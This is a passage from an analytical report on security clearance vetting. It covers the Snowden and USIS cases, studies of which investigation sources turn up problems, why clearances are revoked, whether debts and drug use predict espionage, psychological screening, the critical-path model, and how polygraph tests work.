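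Snowden's colleagues in Hawaii noticed his lateness and his quarrels with managers, and one remembered him defending Chelsea Manning, the soldier who had given secret files to WikiLeaks. These would have been weak grounds for a security report. There were stronger grounds when he asked several co-workers for their security credentials, which let him reach files his own account could not. The committee thought he had misled these co-workers, so they may not have realised there was anything to report. One of them later lost their clearance and resigned.

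Snowden removed more than 1.5 million documents, by the House Intelligence Committee's count, and needed no advanced computer skills. He used two ordinary downloading programs that the NSA kept on its classified networks for administrators, and he used his administrator's privileges to search other employees' drives. Tighter limits on his account would have reduced the damage regardless of how anyone judged his character. They would have been harder to design than limits for Teixeira, because moving large numbers of files between servers was part of Snowden's job. In August 2016, the NSA had still not finished four of the network fixes it planned after the leaks, according to the committee.

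### The dispute over USIS

USIS maintained that it had followed "all OPM-mandated procedures and protocols" in Snowden's case (The Washington Times, 2014). The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) ran most federal background investigations at the time and hired contractors to do much of the work. If USIS was right, the procedures were too weak, because they let an investigator close a file on a former CIA employee without contacting the CIA.

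USIS also faced a much broader accusation of fraud. Its contract required it to review each investigation's quality before sending it to OPM, which paid 90% of the fee on delivery. Blake Percival, a USIS director, sued in 2011, alleging that managers were "dumping" cases, or sending them in as finished without the review. He said the company had fired him for refusing to take part. The Justice Department joined the case and alleged that USIS had dumped at least 665,000 investigations between March 2008 and September 2012, about 40% of its total, according to the House Oversight Committee Democratic staff's *Contracting Out Security Clearance Investigations* (2014). In 2011, OPM had noticed that four USIS employees had released 13,113 reports in a single week, which the company blamed on a gap in OPM's systems. USIS later settled the case by giving up at least $30 million that OPM owed it,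 according to Robertson's *US settles fraud case with company behind Snowden's background check*.

Snowden's reinvestigation fell within that period, but his file may still have been reviewed. Even if it wasn't, the investigation itself may have been sound. OPM checked a sample of 1,100 of the 103,369 cases that USIS had allegedly dumped and then closed itself under a second contract. It judged 90.7% of the sample complete or missing only items whose absence the investigator had explained. Another 6.1% were incomplete but good enough to adjudicate, and 3.2% had real gaps. At that rate, about 3,300 of all 103,369 cases would have such gaps.

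OPM was assessing its own programme, and its inspector general thought it had been lenient. For *Results of the OIG's Special Review of OPM's Quality Assessment* (2015), the inspector general's office re-examined 120 of the 1,100 cases and disagreed with OPM's acceptance of 21. In 13 of these, no note explained the missing material. Another five lacked a police check or an employment record, and in the other three OPM had not retrieved earlier files that contained negative information. OPM agreed with the inspector general about the five but defended its approach to the other 16.

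The 21 cases don't give a reliable failure rate, because the inspector general chose 10 of the 120 from files that OPM had already marked as deficient. He also did not assess how serious the gaps were. Most dumped investigations were probably adequate by OPM's standards, but a minority went to adjudicators with gaps that a review should have caught. Neither check tested whether filling those gaps would have changed anyone's clearance.

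### Rahman and Laatsch

Asif Rahman had worked for the CIA since 2016 when he leaked secret analyses of Israel's plans to attack Iran, which appeared on social media in October 2024. He admitted downloading, printing and distributing secrets on several occasions, according to NDTV's *Ex-CIA Analyst Jailed For Over 3 Years For Leaking Classified Information*. When a judge sentenced him to 37 months in prison in June 2025, she told him that "something must have been going on" for him to act as he did (The Intercept, 2025). Her remark suggests a change in his life that no check in 2016 could have found. His vetting file is not public, so outsiders can't tell whether later checks missed anything.

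Nathan Laatsch's case is better documented. He joined DIA in 2019 and worked as an IT specialist in its Insider Threat Division, which looks for employees who might spy or leak. In early 2025 he emailed a foreign government, condemning the Trump administration and offering secrets. An FBI agent posing as that government's representative replied. Laatsch copied intelligence by hand, hid the notes in his socks, and on 1 May left a thumb drive with nine documents in a park in Virginia, according to ALXnow's *Alexandria man pleads guilty to providing classified information to a foreign government*. The FBI arrested him on 29 May, after he had handed over more classified information. He pleaded guilty on 26 August 2026 and faces up to life in prison when a judge sentences him on 27 January 2027.

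None of the four failures clearly fits Laatsch's case. He said he acted because of what the administration had recently done, so investigators in 2019 may have had no warning sign to find, share or overlook. He also said he did not need money, so later automated checks of credit and police records would probably have shown nothing.

His job also gave him some protection from investigation by his own office. According to ClearanceJobs, he told the undercover agent that colleagues could not easily open a case on him because they would first have to change his permissions, which he would notice. Cameras at DIA recorded him hiding his notes, but it is unclear whether they were installed before or after the FBI identified him. The investigation began only because the government he had written to, reportedly Germany's, told the United States about his offer, which a hostile government would have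 had no reason to do.

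## Which sources in a background investigation turn up disqualifying information?

When USIS reinvestigated Edward Snowden, it interviewed his mother and his girlfriend but not his former supervisors at the CIA. Studies of source yield show how much the choice of sources can matter. Source yield is the share of contacts with a given source, such as an employer, an ex-spouse or a credit record, that turn up a problem ("issue information"). Most of these problems don't disqualify anyone, and source yield doesn't measure how many spies the checks kept out.

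### How often investigations end in refusal

In a spring 1995 pilot, case analysts at the Defense Department's investigative service rated 12,212 completed investigations by how much negative information each contained. *Screening of Personnel Security Investigations*, by Crawford and Riedel, compares these ratings with adjudicators' later decisions. The cases included new applicants and people due for a periodic reinvestigation, and were not selected for having problems.

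| Analysts' rating | Investigations | Clearance granted or kept | Clearance refused or revoked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2,896 (24%) | 2,866 | 1 |
| Minor negative information | 7,500 (61%) | 7,168 | 6 |
| Major negative information | 1,816 (15%) | 1,387 | 92 |
| All | 12,212 | 11,421 | 99 |

The other 692 cases needed more information or another step before a decision. Three-quarters of the investigations contained something negative, yet adjudicators refused or revoked a clearance in only 0.8% of them. Even major negative information led to refusal only about 5% of the time. Only one person with nothing negative on file was refused, and that person was married to a foreign national.

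Files with no problems or only minor ones rarely led to refusal, so Crawford and Riedel, of the Defense Personnel Security Research Center (PERSEREC), recommended letting a computer system screen such files. PERSEREC, a Defense Department research unit, later developed such a system. From 2009 it automatically approved about 30% of Secret clearances at the defence organisations that used it, according to PERSEREC's *Past Achievements*.

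An older survey, the DCI Security Committee's *Personnel Security Survey* (1980), found a higher rate of refusal, partly because it counted people whom agencies declined to hire as well as those denied a clearance. It covered 5,204 investigations at ten US intelligence and related agencies. The investigations turned up adverse information about 24% of their subjects, and the agencies rejected 4.9% of all subjects.

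Agencies differed greatly in how often they rejected people over adverse information. The State Department's investigations found such information in about 24% of cases, but none ended in rejection. The FBI found it for 52 of 136 special agent applicants and rejected all 52. The committee could not establish exactly why agencies differed, but suggested that some had stricter standards, different kinds of applicants or different investigative practices.

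### What applicants disclose and what other sources add

*SSBI Source Yield* (Carney, 1996) examined the full background investigation that agencies used for their most sensitive clearances. Five experienced adjudicators reviewed files from the CIA, the Defense Department, the Office of Personnel Management and the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. The analysis covered 1,028 cases, all first investigations of people aged 28 or older that had turned up at least one issue. The first issue listed was money in 28% of cases, foreign influence in 15%, and allegiance in only two cases.

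Most of the information came from the applicants. The questionnaire revealed an issue in 60% of cases, and the interview with the applicant did so in another 21%. Other sources revealed the issue in the remaining 19%.

The table shows two measures for each of the other sources. Total yield includes information that confirmed a known issue. The last two columns count only cases in which the source revealed something the applicant had not disclosed.

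| Source | Cases where investigators used it | Total yield | Cases with undisclosed information | Share with undisclosed information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ex-spouse interviews | 163 | 62% | 20 | 12.3% |
| Medical records | 219 | 64% | 16 | 7.3% |
| Financial records | 987 | 29% | 71 | 7.2% |
| Medical interviews | 178 | 60% | 10 | 5.6% |
| Employment interviews | 1,005 | 24% | 56 | 5.6% |
| References the investigator found | 963 | 18% | 40 | 4.2% |
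| Interviews with relatives | 204 | 53% | 8 | 3.9% |
| Employment records | 970 | 14% | 37 | 3.8% |
| Local police and court records | 1,001 | 30% | 33 | 3.3% |
| References the applicant listed | 928 | 15% | 30 | 3.2% |
| Interviews with neighbours | 983 | 10% | 23 | 2.3% |
| FBI name check | 1,008 | 9% | 12 | 1.2% |
| FBI fingerprint check | 1,004 | 8% | 7 | 0.7% |
| Residence records | 556 | 4% | 0 | 0% |
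| Birth records | 909 | 2% | 0 | 0% |
| Education records | 666 | 1% | 0 | 0% |

Employers were better sources of undisclosed information than the references an applicant chose, which supports the criticism of Snowden's reinvestigation. But the difference is modest, and even employers revealed something new in only about one case in eighteen.

All of these yields would be lower in ordinary investigations, because Carney excluded people with no issues. The share of investigations that contain an issue was 24% in the 1980 survey and 76% in the 1995 pilot, which counted even minor negative information. Multiplying each share by the 7.2% yield for financial records suggests that those records would reveal something undisclosed in about 2% to 6% of all investigations. This range is rough because the studies defined issues differently and covered different groups of people. The team also chose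 cases differently at each agency, so Carney could not calculate margins of error.

Some people probably admit to a debt or an arrest because they expect investigators to find it anyway, so applicants might disclose less if agencies stopped checking. The 81% figure is therefore not evidence that agencies could rely on asking applicants and skip the other checks. The figure also doesn't measure how many people hid something that no source revealed, because the study would have left out files that contained no issue.

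Confirmation from other sources is also valuable, since applicants may admit to a problem but play it down. Carney's advice was to "listen to the Subject, but investigate with other sources". The team examined 177 cases in which neither the questionnaire nor the interview had given solid evidence of the first issue. In 46 of them, all at the CIA, that evidence came from a polygraph examination. Of the 177 applicants, 45 were refused or resigned over security issues, most often involving money, personal conduct or drugs. In 93.3% of those 45 cases, the applicant had described the problem as less serious than other sources did.

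That percentage amounts to 42 people and can't be applied to applicants in general. The team selected these cases because the applicant had not provided solid evidence, so it was likely to find understatement. The percentage is better evidence about people who conceal serious problems, the people the other sources are most needed to catch.

The study was originally meant to help a government committee decide whether investigators should look back seven years or ten. Looking back seven years was enough to find the issue in 97.6% of all cases, but in only 86.6% of those where the applicant had not disclosed it. Carney thought the results could support either limit. The DCI Security Committee had earlier estimated that a seven-year limit would miss 11% of the information that led agencies to reject someone.

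A source's yield may also change over time. In the 1980 survey, credit checks produced less adverse information than would be expected from how often investigators used them. In Carney's study, financial records revealed undisclosed issues in more cases than any other source in the table. Better credit records might explain part of the change, but the two studies measured yield differently. Residence and education records did poorly in both.

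### Why people lose clearances they already hold

Carney's cases show what investigators found when people first applied. Fischer and Morgan studied people who already had clearances. They found that the Defense Department's main adjudication offices revoked 2,033 clearances in fiscal year 1998, affecting under 0.1% of the department's cleared workforce. The 864 cases they coded included nearly all the officers, civilian employees and contractors, but only a fifth of most enlisted personnel, who accounted for about three-quarters of all revocations.

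How a revocation case began depended heavily on the type of job. Periodic reinvestigations started 28% of cases among civilian employees and 21% among contractors, but only 13% among officers and 6% among enlisted personnel. In the military, nearly half of cases began with a failed drug test, a report of crime or a prosecution. Commanders supervise service members closely and the services test them for drugs, so problems often surface before a reinvestigation is due. Among contractors, 43% of cases, the largest share, began with a special inquiry. Investigators open these inquiries to follow up earlier adverse information, and the files often did not record where that information came from.

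Only two of 860 cases began with a report from a family member or co-worker. Fischer and Morgan interpreted the scarcity of information from co-workers as reluctance to report one another. They may be right, but some co-workers probably told a supervisor, whose report then went into the file. Supervisors provided 13% of the source references in military cases. Colleagues' suspicions played a much larger part in the investigations of Ames and Montes, but those were espionage cases, and hardly any of these revocations involved spying.

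When adjudicators wrote to someone to explain why they meant to revoke a clearance, they usually had several reasons. The table gives each reason's share of all the serious reasons in those letters.

| Reason | Enlisted | Officers | Civilian employees | Contractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal conduct | 30% | 27% | 19% | 23% |
| Personal conduct | 22% | 25% | 25% | 16% |
| Drug use | 14% | 11% | 9% | 18% |
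| Money problems | 13% | 11% | 20% | 11% |
| Alcohol abuse | 9% | 4% | 9% | 13% |
| False answers on the questionnaire | 5% | 6% | 8% | 13% |
| Sexual behaviour | 5% | 6% | 3% | 5% |
| Mental health | 2% | 6% | 6% | Under 1% |

The categories overlap. Adjudicators could list drug possession as a crime, and they nearly always cited personal conduct alongside something more specific. About half of the personal-conduct findings were general judgments that someone seemed unreliable or untrustworthy. Most of the rest involved refusing to cooperate or giving false information.

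Allegiance was not a reason in any of the coded cases, and violations of security rules made up less than 1% of the reasons. Adjudicators mostly removed people for conduct that would worry many employers, even in jobs that don't involve secrets. These figures don't show whether such conduct predicts espionage.

The process was also slow. The final revocation came an average of about 11 months after the first report for enlisted personnel, nearly 12 months for civilian employees and more than 14 months for officers. Commanders normally suspended a service member's access in the meantime, but civilians sometimes kept theirs.

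The low revocation rate doesn't show that nearly everyone else was trustworthy, because lenient adjudicators or weak checks would also keep it low.

### Why ex-spouses look productive in one study and useless in the other

In Carney's study, ex-spouses were the source most likely to reveal something an applicant had hidden. Fischer and Morgan's results contradict this less than they appear to. In their study, ex-spouses provided less than 1% of source references in every group, and Fischer and Morgan questioned whether seeking them out was worth the effort.

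Much of the difference comes from what each study counted. Carney divided the number of productive interviews by the number of interviews held. Fischer and Morgan counted how often each source appeared among all the information behind revocations, without adjusting for how often it was consulted. Most people have no ex-spouse to interview, so ex-spouse interviews can contribute only a small share of the total, even if they are often productive. In Carney's data, ex-spouses rank first by rate but eighth by number of cases, with 20 compared with 71 for financial records.

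The adjudicators' files that Fischer and Morgan used also left out some of what ex-spouses had said, because they did not contain the investigators' reports. Fischer and Morgan could record an ex-spouse as a source only if a letter or other document in the file mentioned one. If an ex-wife told an investigator about an arrest and the investigator then obtained the police report, the adjudicator's letter might mention only the police. When researchers coded the event that started a case, they also credited anything learned during a reinvestigation to the reinvestigation itself.

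The two groups of people also differed. Carney's were applicants undergoing their first full investigation, in which investigators routinely sought out former spouses. Many of the people who lost clearances were young enlisted personnel whose cases began with an arrest or a positive drug test, and a former spouse could add little to a positive test.

Carney's measure is the better guide to whether investigators should interview an ex-spouse, because it shows what one more interview is likely to add. It doesn't show whether the information is reliable. Former partners may know about hidden debts or drinking, but some have reasons to exaggerate. Two-thirds of the total yield from ex-spouses corroborated an issue rather than providing first-hand proof, and Carney did not report how many of the 20 undisclosed findings led to a refusal.

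### Reinvestigating in two phases

PERSEREC used its research on what each source yields to design a cheaper reinvestigation, in which investigators begin with the more productive sources and use the others only if the first ones turn up a possible problem. *Implementation of a Two-Phase SSBI-PR at DSS* (Kramer, Crawford and Richmond, 2005) evaluated the scheme after the Defense Security Service had used it for a year.

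The design drew on a 2001 study of 4,721 reinvestigations at the same four agencies that Carney studied. The questionnaire, employee interview and credit report together identified 87% to 95% of the cases with relevant issues, depending on the agency, and 92% to 100% of the cases in which the agency took action.

Besides those three sources, the first phase included police checks, employment interviews, interviews with ex-spouses and most other records. The second phase added only neighbours, residence records and character references, whether the employee had listed them or the investigator had found them by asking others.

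References that investigators found for themselves had looked much more useful in the 1980 survey. About 38% of the adverse findings that cited these references led agencies to decide against the person, compared with 17% of those that cited police records. But some agencies did not routinely interview applicants then, so references may have revealed things that an interview would have brought out. Most people in the survey had also never been investigated before, whereas the two-phase scheme applied only to people who had already passed one full investigation.

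In fiscal year 2003, the Defense Security Service reinvestigated 15,668 people under the scheme and moved 2,341 of them (15%) to the second phase. To find out what the scheme had missed, the service reopened a random sample of 391 cases that had ended after the first phase and consulted the remaining sources. Those sources revealed nothing relevant in 387 of the cases.

The other four cases contained the following new information:

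- An employee was marrying, or had recently married, a British citizen.
- A neighbour thought an employee might be behind on some bills, possibly because of a mix-up in the post.
- An employee spent a lot of money.
- An employee had reportedly attended an alcohol programme while stationed in Japan.

Two evaluators with long careers in counterintelligence thought this information had limited importance, though Ames's co-workers had also commented on his spending. The two-phase scheme would have kept co-worker interviews, because employment interviews were part of the first phase.

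If the sample is representative, the scheme missed relevant information in about 1% of the 13,327 cases that ended early, or roughly 140 people. The true number could plausibly be from about 40 to 350, because the sample contained only four such cases. The evaluators would have sent 21 of the 391 cases to the second phase, including three of the four with new information. Most of the misses therefore came from how investigators applied the rule, and a slightly more cautious reading would have avoided them.

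Kramer and colleagues estimated that the scheme cut the cost of reinvestigations by 22%. Interviews with references and neighbours had once made up about 42% of that cost, but a rule change reduced their average number from 3.8 to 2.4. Kramer and colleagues therefore scaled the saving for each case that ended early down from 42% to 26%. Since 85% of cases ended early, the overall saving was 22% (0.85 × 26%). The true figure may be somewhat higher, because the rule change had also reduced the total cost of a reinvestigation, and they did not adjust for that.

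One reason to be cautious about the results is that PERSEREC was evaluating a scheme it had designed itself. It was also closely involved in the wider system. According to PERSEREC, it drafted the government-wide adjudicative guidelines that the president approved in 1997 and 2006. The results also depend on the quality of the interviews. GAO's *Inadequate Personnel Security Investigations Pose National Security Risks* reports that most of the 530 Defense Security Service investigations reviewed did not meet federal standards. Investigators had sometimes failed to verify a person's residence, citizenship or employment. Better interviews might have turned up new information in some of the 387 cases that had none.

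The trial is still good evidence that interviewing every neighbour and reference in every reinvestigation was poor value, at least for finding ordinary issues. It was far too small to test whether those interviews catch spies. If 10 in every 100,000 cleared people were spies, a random sample of 391 would have about a 4% chance of containing at least one.

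## Do debts, drug use and past offences predict espionage or leaking?

Crime, drugs, money problems and dishonesty account for most revoked clearances. Because spies are so rare, researchers who track people over time have tested whether such conduct predicts early discharge from the armed forces, which is much more common.

### Navy files and later discharges

*An Analysis of Security Background Investigation Data with Relation to Subsequent Discharge* (Koucheravy, 1988) examined the files of 564 sailors who joined the US Navy between 1979 and 1982. Their background investigations began within three months of enlistment, so the files mostly describe their lives as civilians. 205 of the sailors completed their first term satisfactorily. The Navy discharged the other 359 early for misconduct, drug or alcohol abuse, a court martial, a "character or behavior disorder", or homosexuality, which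 it then treated as grounds for discharge.

The table combines the five kinds of discharge. The ratio shows how much more common each finding was among discharged sailors. Leaving out the discharges for homosexuality barely changes the first three ratios.

| Finding in the file | Good service | Early discharge | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any issue information | 60% | 81% | 1.35 |
| Drug use | 13% | 33% | 2.5 |
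| Major crime | 12% | 26% | 2.2 |
| Recommendation score of zero or below | 2% | 28% | about 11 |

Koucheravy writes that roughly 40% of the sailors who served well had issue information on file, but his own counts give 123 of 205, or 60%. He seems to have quoted the share who had no issue information. With the corrected figure, the comparison is 60% against 81%, so the mere presence of a problem is a weak predictor of how a sailor will turn out.

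Drug use and major crime were more informative. About 5% of all investigated recruits received one of the five discharges. With a ratio of 2.5, about 12% of recruits with a record of drug use would have received one, so nearly nine in ten would still have avoided it.

Past conduct predicted best when it resembled the later offence. Of the sailors discharged for drug or alcohol abuse, 44% had a record of drug use, and of those discharged after a court martial, 40% had a major crime on file. But sailors discharged for character or behaviour disorders were no more likely to have a major crime on file than those who served well. Smoking marijuana at 17 is less like selling secrets than like failing a drug test at 20, so these figures probably overstate how well drug use predicts espionage.

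The recommendation score looks like much the best predictor. Investigators asked people who knew each sailor whether they would recommend the sailor for a position of trust. Koucheravy added one point for each recommendation, subtracted one if the person declined to comment or recommended the sailor only with supervision, and subtracted three if the person refused to recommend the sailor. But he chose this scoring system from several he tried, partly because it fitted these files best, and he did not test it on new ones. Sixty-two files contained no recommendation, and 61 of them belonged to discharged sailors. Investigators may have abandoned some of those interviews once the sailor was in trouble, in which case the trouble led to the low score and the score could not have predicted it.

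### Recruits who passed the screening

Crawford and Wiskoff, who worked at PERSEREC, followed a much larger group in *Screening Enlisted Accessions for Sensitive Military Jobs* (1988). Each service questioned recruits before requesting a background investigation for a sensitive job, and turned away those it expected to fail. Crawford and Wiskoff compared the recruits who passed with all others who joined in fiscal years 1983 and 1984. The table shows the share of each group that each service discharged as unsuitable within 36 months. The special background investigation was required for access to the most restricted intelligence.

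| Service | Special background investigation | Other background investigation | All other recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 9.9% | 9.1% | 13.4% |
| Army | 12.4% | 19.2% | 21.2% |
| Navy | 6.5% | 12.5% | 14.8% |
| Marine Corps | 5.8% | None | 19.9% |

Together, the services discharged about 11% of the 29,138 screened recruits and 18% of the rest. Security screening can't be credited with the whole difference, because some of the sensitive jobs also required high scores on language or other aptitude tests, and recruits with high scores may be less likely to be discharged anyway.

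The timing of the investigations also favoured the screened groups. The services usually requested investigations during recruit training, so anyone who left before the request counted among "all other recruits". The exception was the Army's second group, for which the Army requested investigations before training began. That group did only slightly better than other soldiers (19.2% against 21.2%).

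The lowest rates were among Navy and Marine recruits who had been interviewed by experienced civilians. These interviews lasted from 20 minutes to three hours, and the interviewers sometimes asked recruits for the worst thing they had ever done. Crawford and Wiskoff thought this method was more effective than the other services' screening. They may be right, but it was also used for some of the most selective jobs, which could explain the low rates.

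Issue information was a poor guide to these differences. Investigators found it for 12% of the Navy's special investigation group and 8.6% of the Air Force's, yet the Navy group had fewer discharges. The issue figures cover two more years of recruits than the discharge figures. The Navy's interviewers also passed what they had learned to the investigators, which probably raised the Navy's count, so the higher figure may reflect more searching questions rather than more problems.

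### What a threefold difference is worth

Suppose that 1 in 10,000 cleared people will spy, and that 30% of future spies but only 10% of everyone else have a record of drug use. Drug use is then three times as common among spies, which statisticians call a likelihood ratio of 3. The ratio updates a forecast as follows:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The chance that someone will spy is about 1 in 3,300 for people with a drug record, compared with 1 in 10,000 for all applicants. If an agency with 100,000 applicants, 10 of them future spies, refused everyone with a drug record, it would turn away about 10,000 people and keep out 3 of the spies. The other 7 would have no drug record, and the chance of spying among people without one is only slightly below average, at about 1 in 12,900.

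Several warning signs together raise the chance of spying more than one alone, but usually by less than multiplying their ratios suggests. Suppose 30% of spies and 10% of others use drugs, and the same percentages are in debt, so each sign has a ratio of 3. If debt and drug use were unrelated within each group, 9% of spies and 1% of others would have both, a ratio of 9. But drug users are more likely than other people to be in debt. If 60% of drug-using spies and 40% of other drug users had debts, 18% of spies and 4% of others would have both, a ratio of only 4.5.

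| What the agency knows | Likelihood ratio | Chance of spying |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Drug use | 3 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| Drug use and debt, unrelated | 9 | about 1 in 1,100 |
| Drug use and debt, related as above | 4.5 | about 1 in 2,200 |
| Drug use and debt, always found together | 3 | about 1 in 3,300 |
| Five unrelated signs, each with a ratio of 3 | 243 | about 1 in 42 |

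Hardly anyone would have all five signs, so the bottom row is less useful than it looks. With the same percentages, about 1 in 400 spies and 1 in 100,000 other people would have all five. An agency with 10 spies that waited for all five signs before acting would almost certainly catch none of the spies.

Nobody has measured these ratios for espionage. If drug use predicted spying as well as it predicted early discharge from the Navy, it would raise the chance of spying to about 1 in 4,000.

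### Psychological tests for every applicant

Personality might predict betrayal better than debts or drug use, because it could cause both. In *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening*, written for PERSEREC, Baweja, McGrath and colleagues (2019) considered whether the Defense Department should test all or most applicants to prevent insider attacks. They reviewed unclassified research and interviewed nine specialists in psychological assessment, eight of them clinical psychologists.

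Baweja and colleagues found research linking insider attacks to narcissism, anger, grievances, poor social skills and some psychiatric conditions, and called the evidence for a link "solid". But they also wrote that most of the traits came from case studies, which can't show how strong a link is or whether it holds in general. For screening, this limitation matters more than the finding, because nobody can calculate how much a test result should change a decision without knowing how strong the link is. They expected the links to be small on average, though similar in size to accepted ones, such as the link between intelligence and success at work.

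They warned that introversion and narcissism are so common that using them for prediction would flag many innocent people. It is also unclear how much of a trait should cause concern, or which end of the scale is worse. Baweja and colleagues link low extraversion to insider attacks, but *Spy the Lie* (Noonan, 2018), a literature review for the Department of Energy, notes that assertiveness and thrill-seeking, both parts of extraversion, are associated with deviance.

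Research on ordinary jobs has firmer results because misconduct there is common enough to count. Baweja and colleagues describe a study of customer service staff in which agreeable, conscientious and emotionally stable employees broke fewer workplace norms, partly because some of them were also more satisfied with their jobs. Other studies found that people with psychopathic traits were more prone to drug abuse, crime and lying when the stakes were high.

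Noonan explains that some researchers who study employee theft emphasise the thief's need for money or deviant past, while others emphasise whether the employer treats staff fairly and deters theft. To the extent that theft depends on the workplace, checks on an applicant's past can't predict it, because the applicant hasn't worked there yet.

Applicants also have good reason to lie on a personality test. Research that Baweja and colleagues cite suggests that 24% to 50% of job applicants deliberately distort their answers, and someone trying to infiltrate an agency would have more reason than most to do so. Some questionnaires include scales that flag suspicious patterns of answers. One method designed for security work relies on a clinician's judgment instead, but the interview and scoring take three to three and a half hours per person, or 150 to 175 years of full-time work for 100,000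 applicants.

Baweja and colleagues concluded that testing everyone was premature. All nine specialists wanted the department to test more applicants, but not every applicant. The report recommended starting with the most sensitive jobs, using a first round of tests to choose a few people for full evaluation, and testing employees later if colleagues or supervisors raised concerns. Stopping even one attack would be a significant benefit, as the report argued, but there was no evidence on whether the tests would stop any.

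The report suggested getting better evidence by counting more common kinds of workplace misconduct before and after introducing the tests. An agency could do this within a few years. Even if misconduct fell, though, the agency would still have to assume that whatever reduces ordinary misconduct also reduces espionage.

### The critical-path model

The best-known attempt to connect ordinary problems with betrayal is the critical-path model. Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, set it out in 2015 after reviewing cases of spying, leaking, sabotage and workplace violence. It has four elements, which tend to occur in this order:

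- **Predispositions:** psychiatric problems, poor social skills, earlier rule-breaking, or ties to criminals or adversaries.
- **Stressors:** events that put the person under pressure, such as a bereavement, debts or a bad performance review.
- **Concerning behaviour:** conduct that others can see, such as security violations, unreported travel or quarrels at work.
- **Poor organisational response:** managers ignore the behaviour, investigate it badly, or make matters worse with a harsh interview or abrupt dismissal.

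Debts, drug use and past offences can enter the path at different points. An arrest counts as a predisposition if it happens before hiring and as concerning behaviour if it happens during employment. On this account, a background investigation predicts little by itself because most of the path comes after it. Shaw and Sellers stress that only a small minority of people with the predispositions ever act against their employers, and that good management can turn someone back. Lang (2018), PERSEREC's director, told a conference on insider threats that most good and bad behaviour comes from how a person's disposition interacts with the environment. He considered initial screening critical but not sufficient.

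Shaw and Sellers' evidence comes from people who offended. In a 2010 study of 24 convicted American spies, 20 had difficulties with alcohol. Shaw and Sellers give no figure for loyal colleagues, but the spies' rate would be at least three times as high only if no more than about 28% of loyal colleagues had such difficulties, counted just as generously. They also report that 92% of insiders had at least one bad experience at work before handing over secrets. The examples include a stressful workplace and interpersonal problems, which most people who have held a job for several years could report.

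Hindsight makes the pattern look even clearer. Shaw and Sellers list Ana Montes's summers with her family in Puerto Rico and her student year in Madrid as travel that may have influenced her loyalties, and her early departure from an urgent Pentagon meeting as concerning behaviour. Nobody would find these details suspicious in a loyal analyst's file. The last element, the organisation's poor response, is especially hard to test with past cases because both inaction and heavy-handed action count, and an inquiry after an attack can nearly always find one or the other.

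Lang's preface to the report by Baweja and colleagues calls the model "a descriptive framework rather than a predictive model". Its developers have since used scores based on it to compare people with clean records, people referred for investigation and known offenders. Average scores rose from each group to the next. That is the right sort of comparison, but it was only a pilot, and averages don't show how many innocent people score as high as a typical offender. Investigators also search an offender's life far more thoroughly than a loyal colleague's, so they would find more stressors and lapses even if the two had lived similar lives. The developers say the model still needs full validation, including studies that follow people over time.

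*Developing a Conceptual Model for Insider Threat* (2018) found several pathways to an attack in 99 British cases, and Noonan concluded that there is no single accepted profile of an insider. The model can help a manager decide what to ask about an employee who is already causing concern, but nobody has shown that it can identify future spies among applicants.

### The case for choosing reliable people

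Defenders of vetting argue that it should select people who are generally reliable and remove those whom a foreign intelligence service could easily exploit. They can argue this without claiming that a drug record identifies a spy. A foreign service can offer money to someone in debt or threaten to expose someone's hidden offence. Excluding such people makes the service's work harder, even if nearly all of them would have stayed loyal.

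Crawford and Wiskoff argued that training someone for a sensitive job is wasteful if the service soon has to discharge him. It is also a security risk, because he returns to civilian life knowing secrets and possibly resentful. They concluded that the services should screen for unsuitability as well as for clearance eligibility.

The Navy files give some idea of what such a policy would achieve. Refusing every recruit with a record of drug use would have lowered the share receiving one of the five early discharges from about 5% to about 4%, but it would have excluded about 14% of recruits, most of whom would have served well. That could be a reasonable trade for a job with plenty of good applicants, but much less so for one that few people can do.

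The clearance guidelines may not be the best way to measure reliability. Crawford and Wiskoff pointed out that the guidelines were not designed to predict unsuitability. A questionnaire about applicants' backgrounds, developed for that purpose, had already predicted discharges during the first year of service.

The argument about exploitation is plausible but harder to check, since no study counts the approaches that foreign services decided not to make. Even if it is correct, employers don't always have to reject applicants who could be exploited. An applicant who admits to an offence and still receives a clearance is harder to blackmail than one who keeps it secret, because the employer already knows. Debt is different, because disclosing it doesn't reduce the applicant's need for money.

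## How accurate is the polygraph as a screening test?

A record of debt or drug use is only indirect evidence about spying. The polygraph is meant to be more direct, because an examiner can ask people whether they have given away secrets and look for signs that they are lying. Agencies that vet their staff mostly use screening polygraphs, in which the examiner asks general questions not tied to a particular incident. But nearly all the research is on specific-incident polygraphs, in which the examiner asks about one known event, such as a theft.

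### How the test works

A polygraph records breathing, sweating, relative blood pressure and often blood flow in the skin while the examinee answers questions. It does not measure lying itself, so the examiner has to infer deception by comparing reactions to different questions.

*A Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of the Comparison Question Polygraph Test* (Honts, Thurber and Handler, 2021) describes the most common method, the comparison question test. The examiner usually asks three relevant questions, about the matter at issue, and three comparison questions, about vaguer misdeeds. In a murder inquiry, a comparison question might be whether the suspect has ever hurt anyone. Most people have, but the examiner steers the suspect towards saying no, so that even an innocent person is lying or at least unsure. The theory is that innocent people react more strongly to the comparison questions and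 guilty people to the relevant ones. The examiner scores the differences in reaction and calls the result truthful, deceptive or inconclusive.

The method therefore relies on innocent people being less troubled by a direct accusation than by a question about ordinary bad behaviour. Someone who fears a false accusation may well react more strongly to the accusation. The National Research Council concluded that anxiety and many other mental and physical processes produce the same responses as deception. It cited evidence that truthful people can react like liars if others believe they are guilty or if they belong to a stigmatised group. In one set of training examinations at the Defense Department's polygraph school, truthful African American examinees failed significantly more often than truthful white examinees. Another set showed no reliable difference in accuracy.

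The examiner's expectations may also affect the result. In *The Polygraph*, a recent debate hosted by CREST, a British research centre on security threats, the psychologist Aldert Vrij argued that examiners who think someone is guilty put more stress on the relevant questions, which makes the person more likely to fail. The National Research Council found hardly any research on this. In one experiment, researchers planted expectations in examiners' minds beforehand and found no effect, but the experiment included only 28 examinations.

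A different method, the concealed information test, checks whether a suspect recognises details of a crime. The examiner lists several possible details, such as the rooms where a body might have been found, and sees whether the suspect reacts most to the true one. Vrij considers this the best polygraph test available, but Honts and colleagues reply that nobody has established its accuracy outside the laboratory. It is also little use for screening, because the examiner needs to know a detail that only a guilty person would recognise, and in screening there may have been no crime.

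### What the National Academies found

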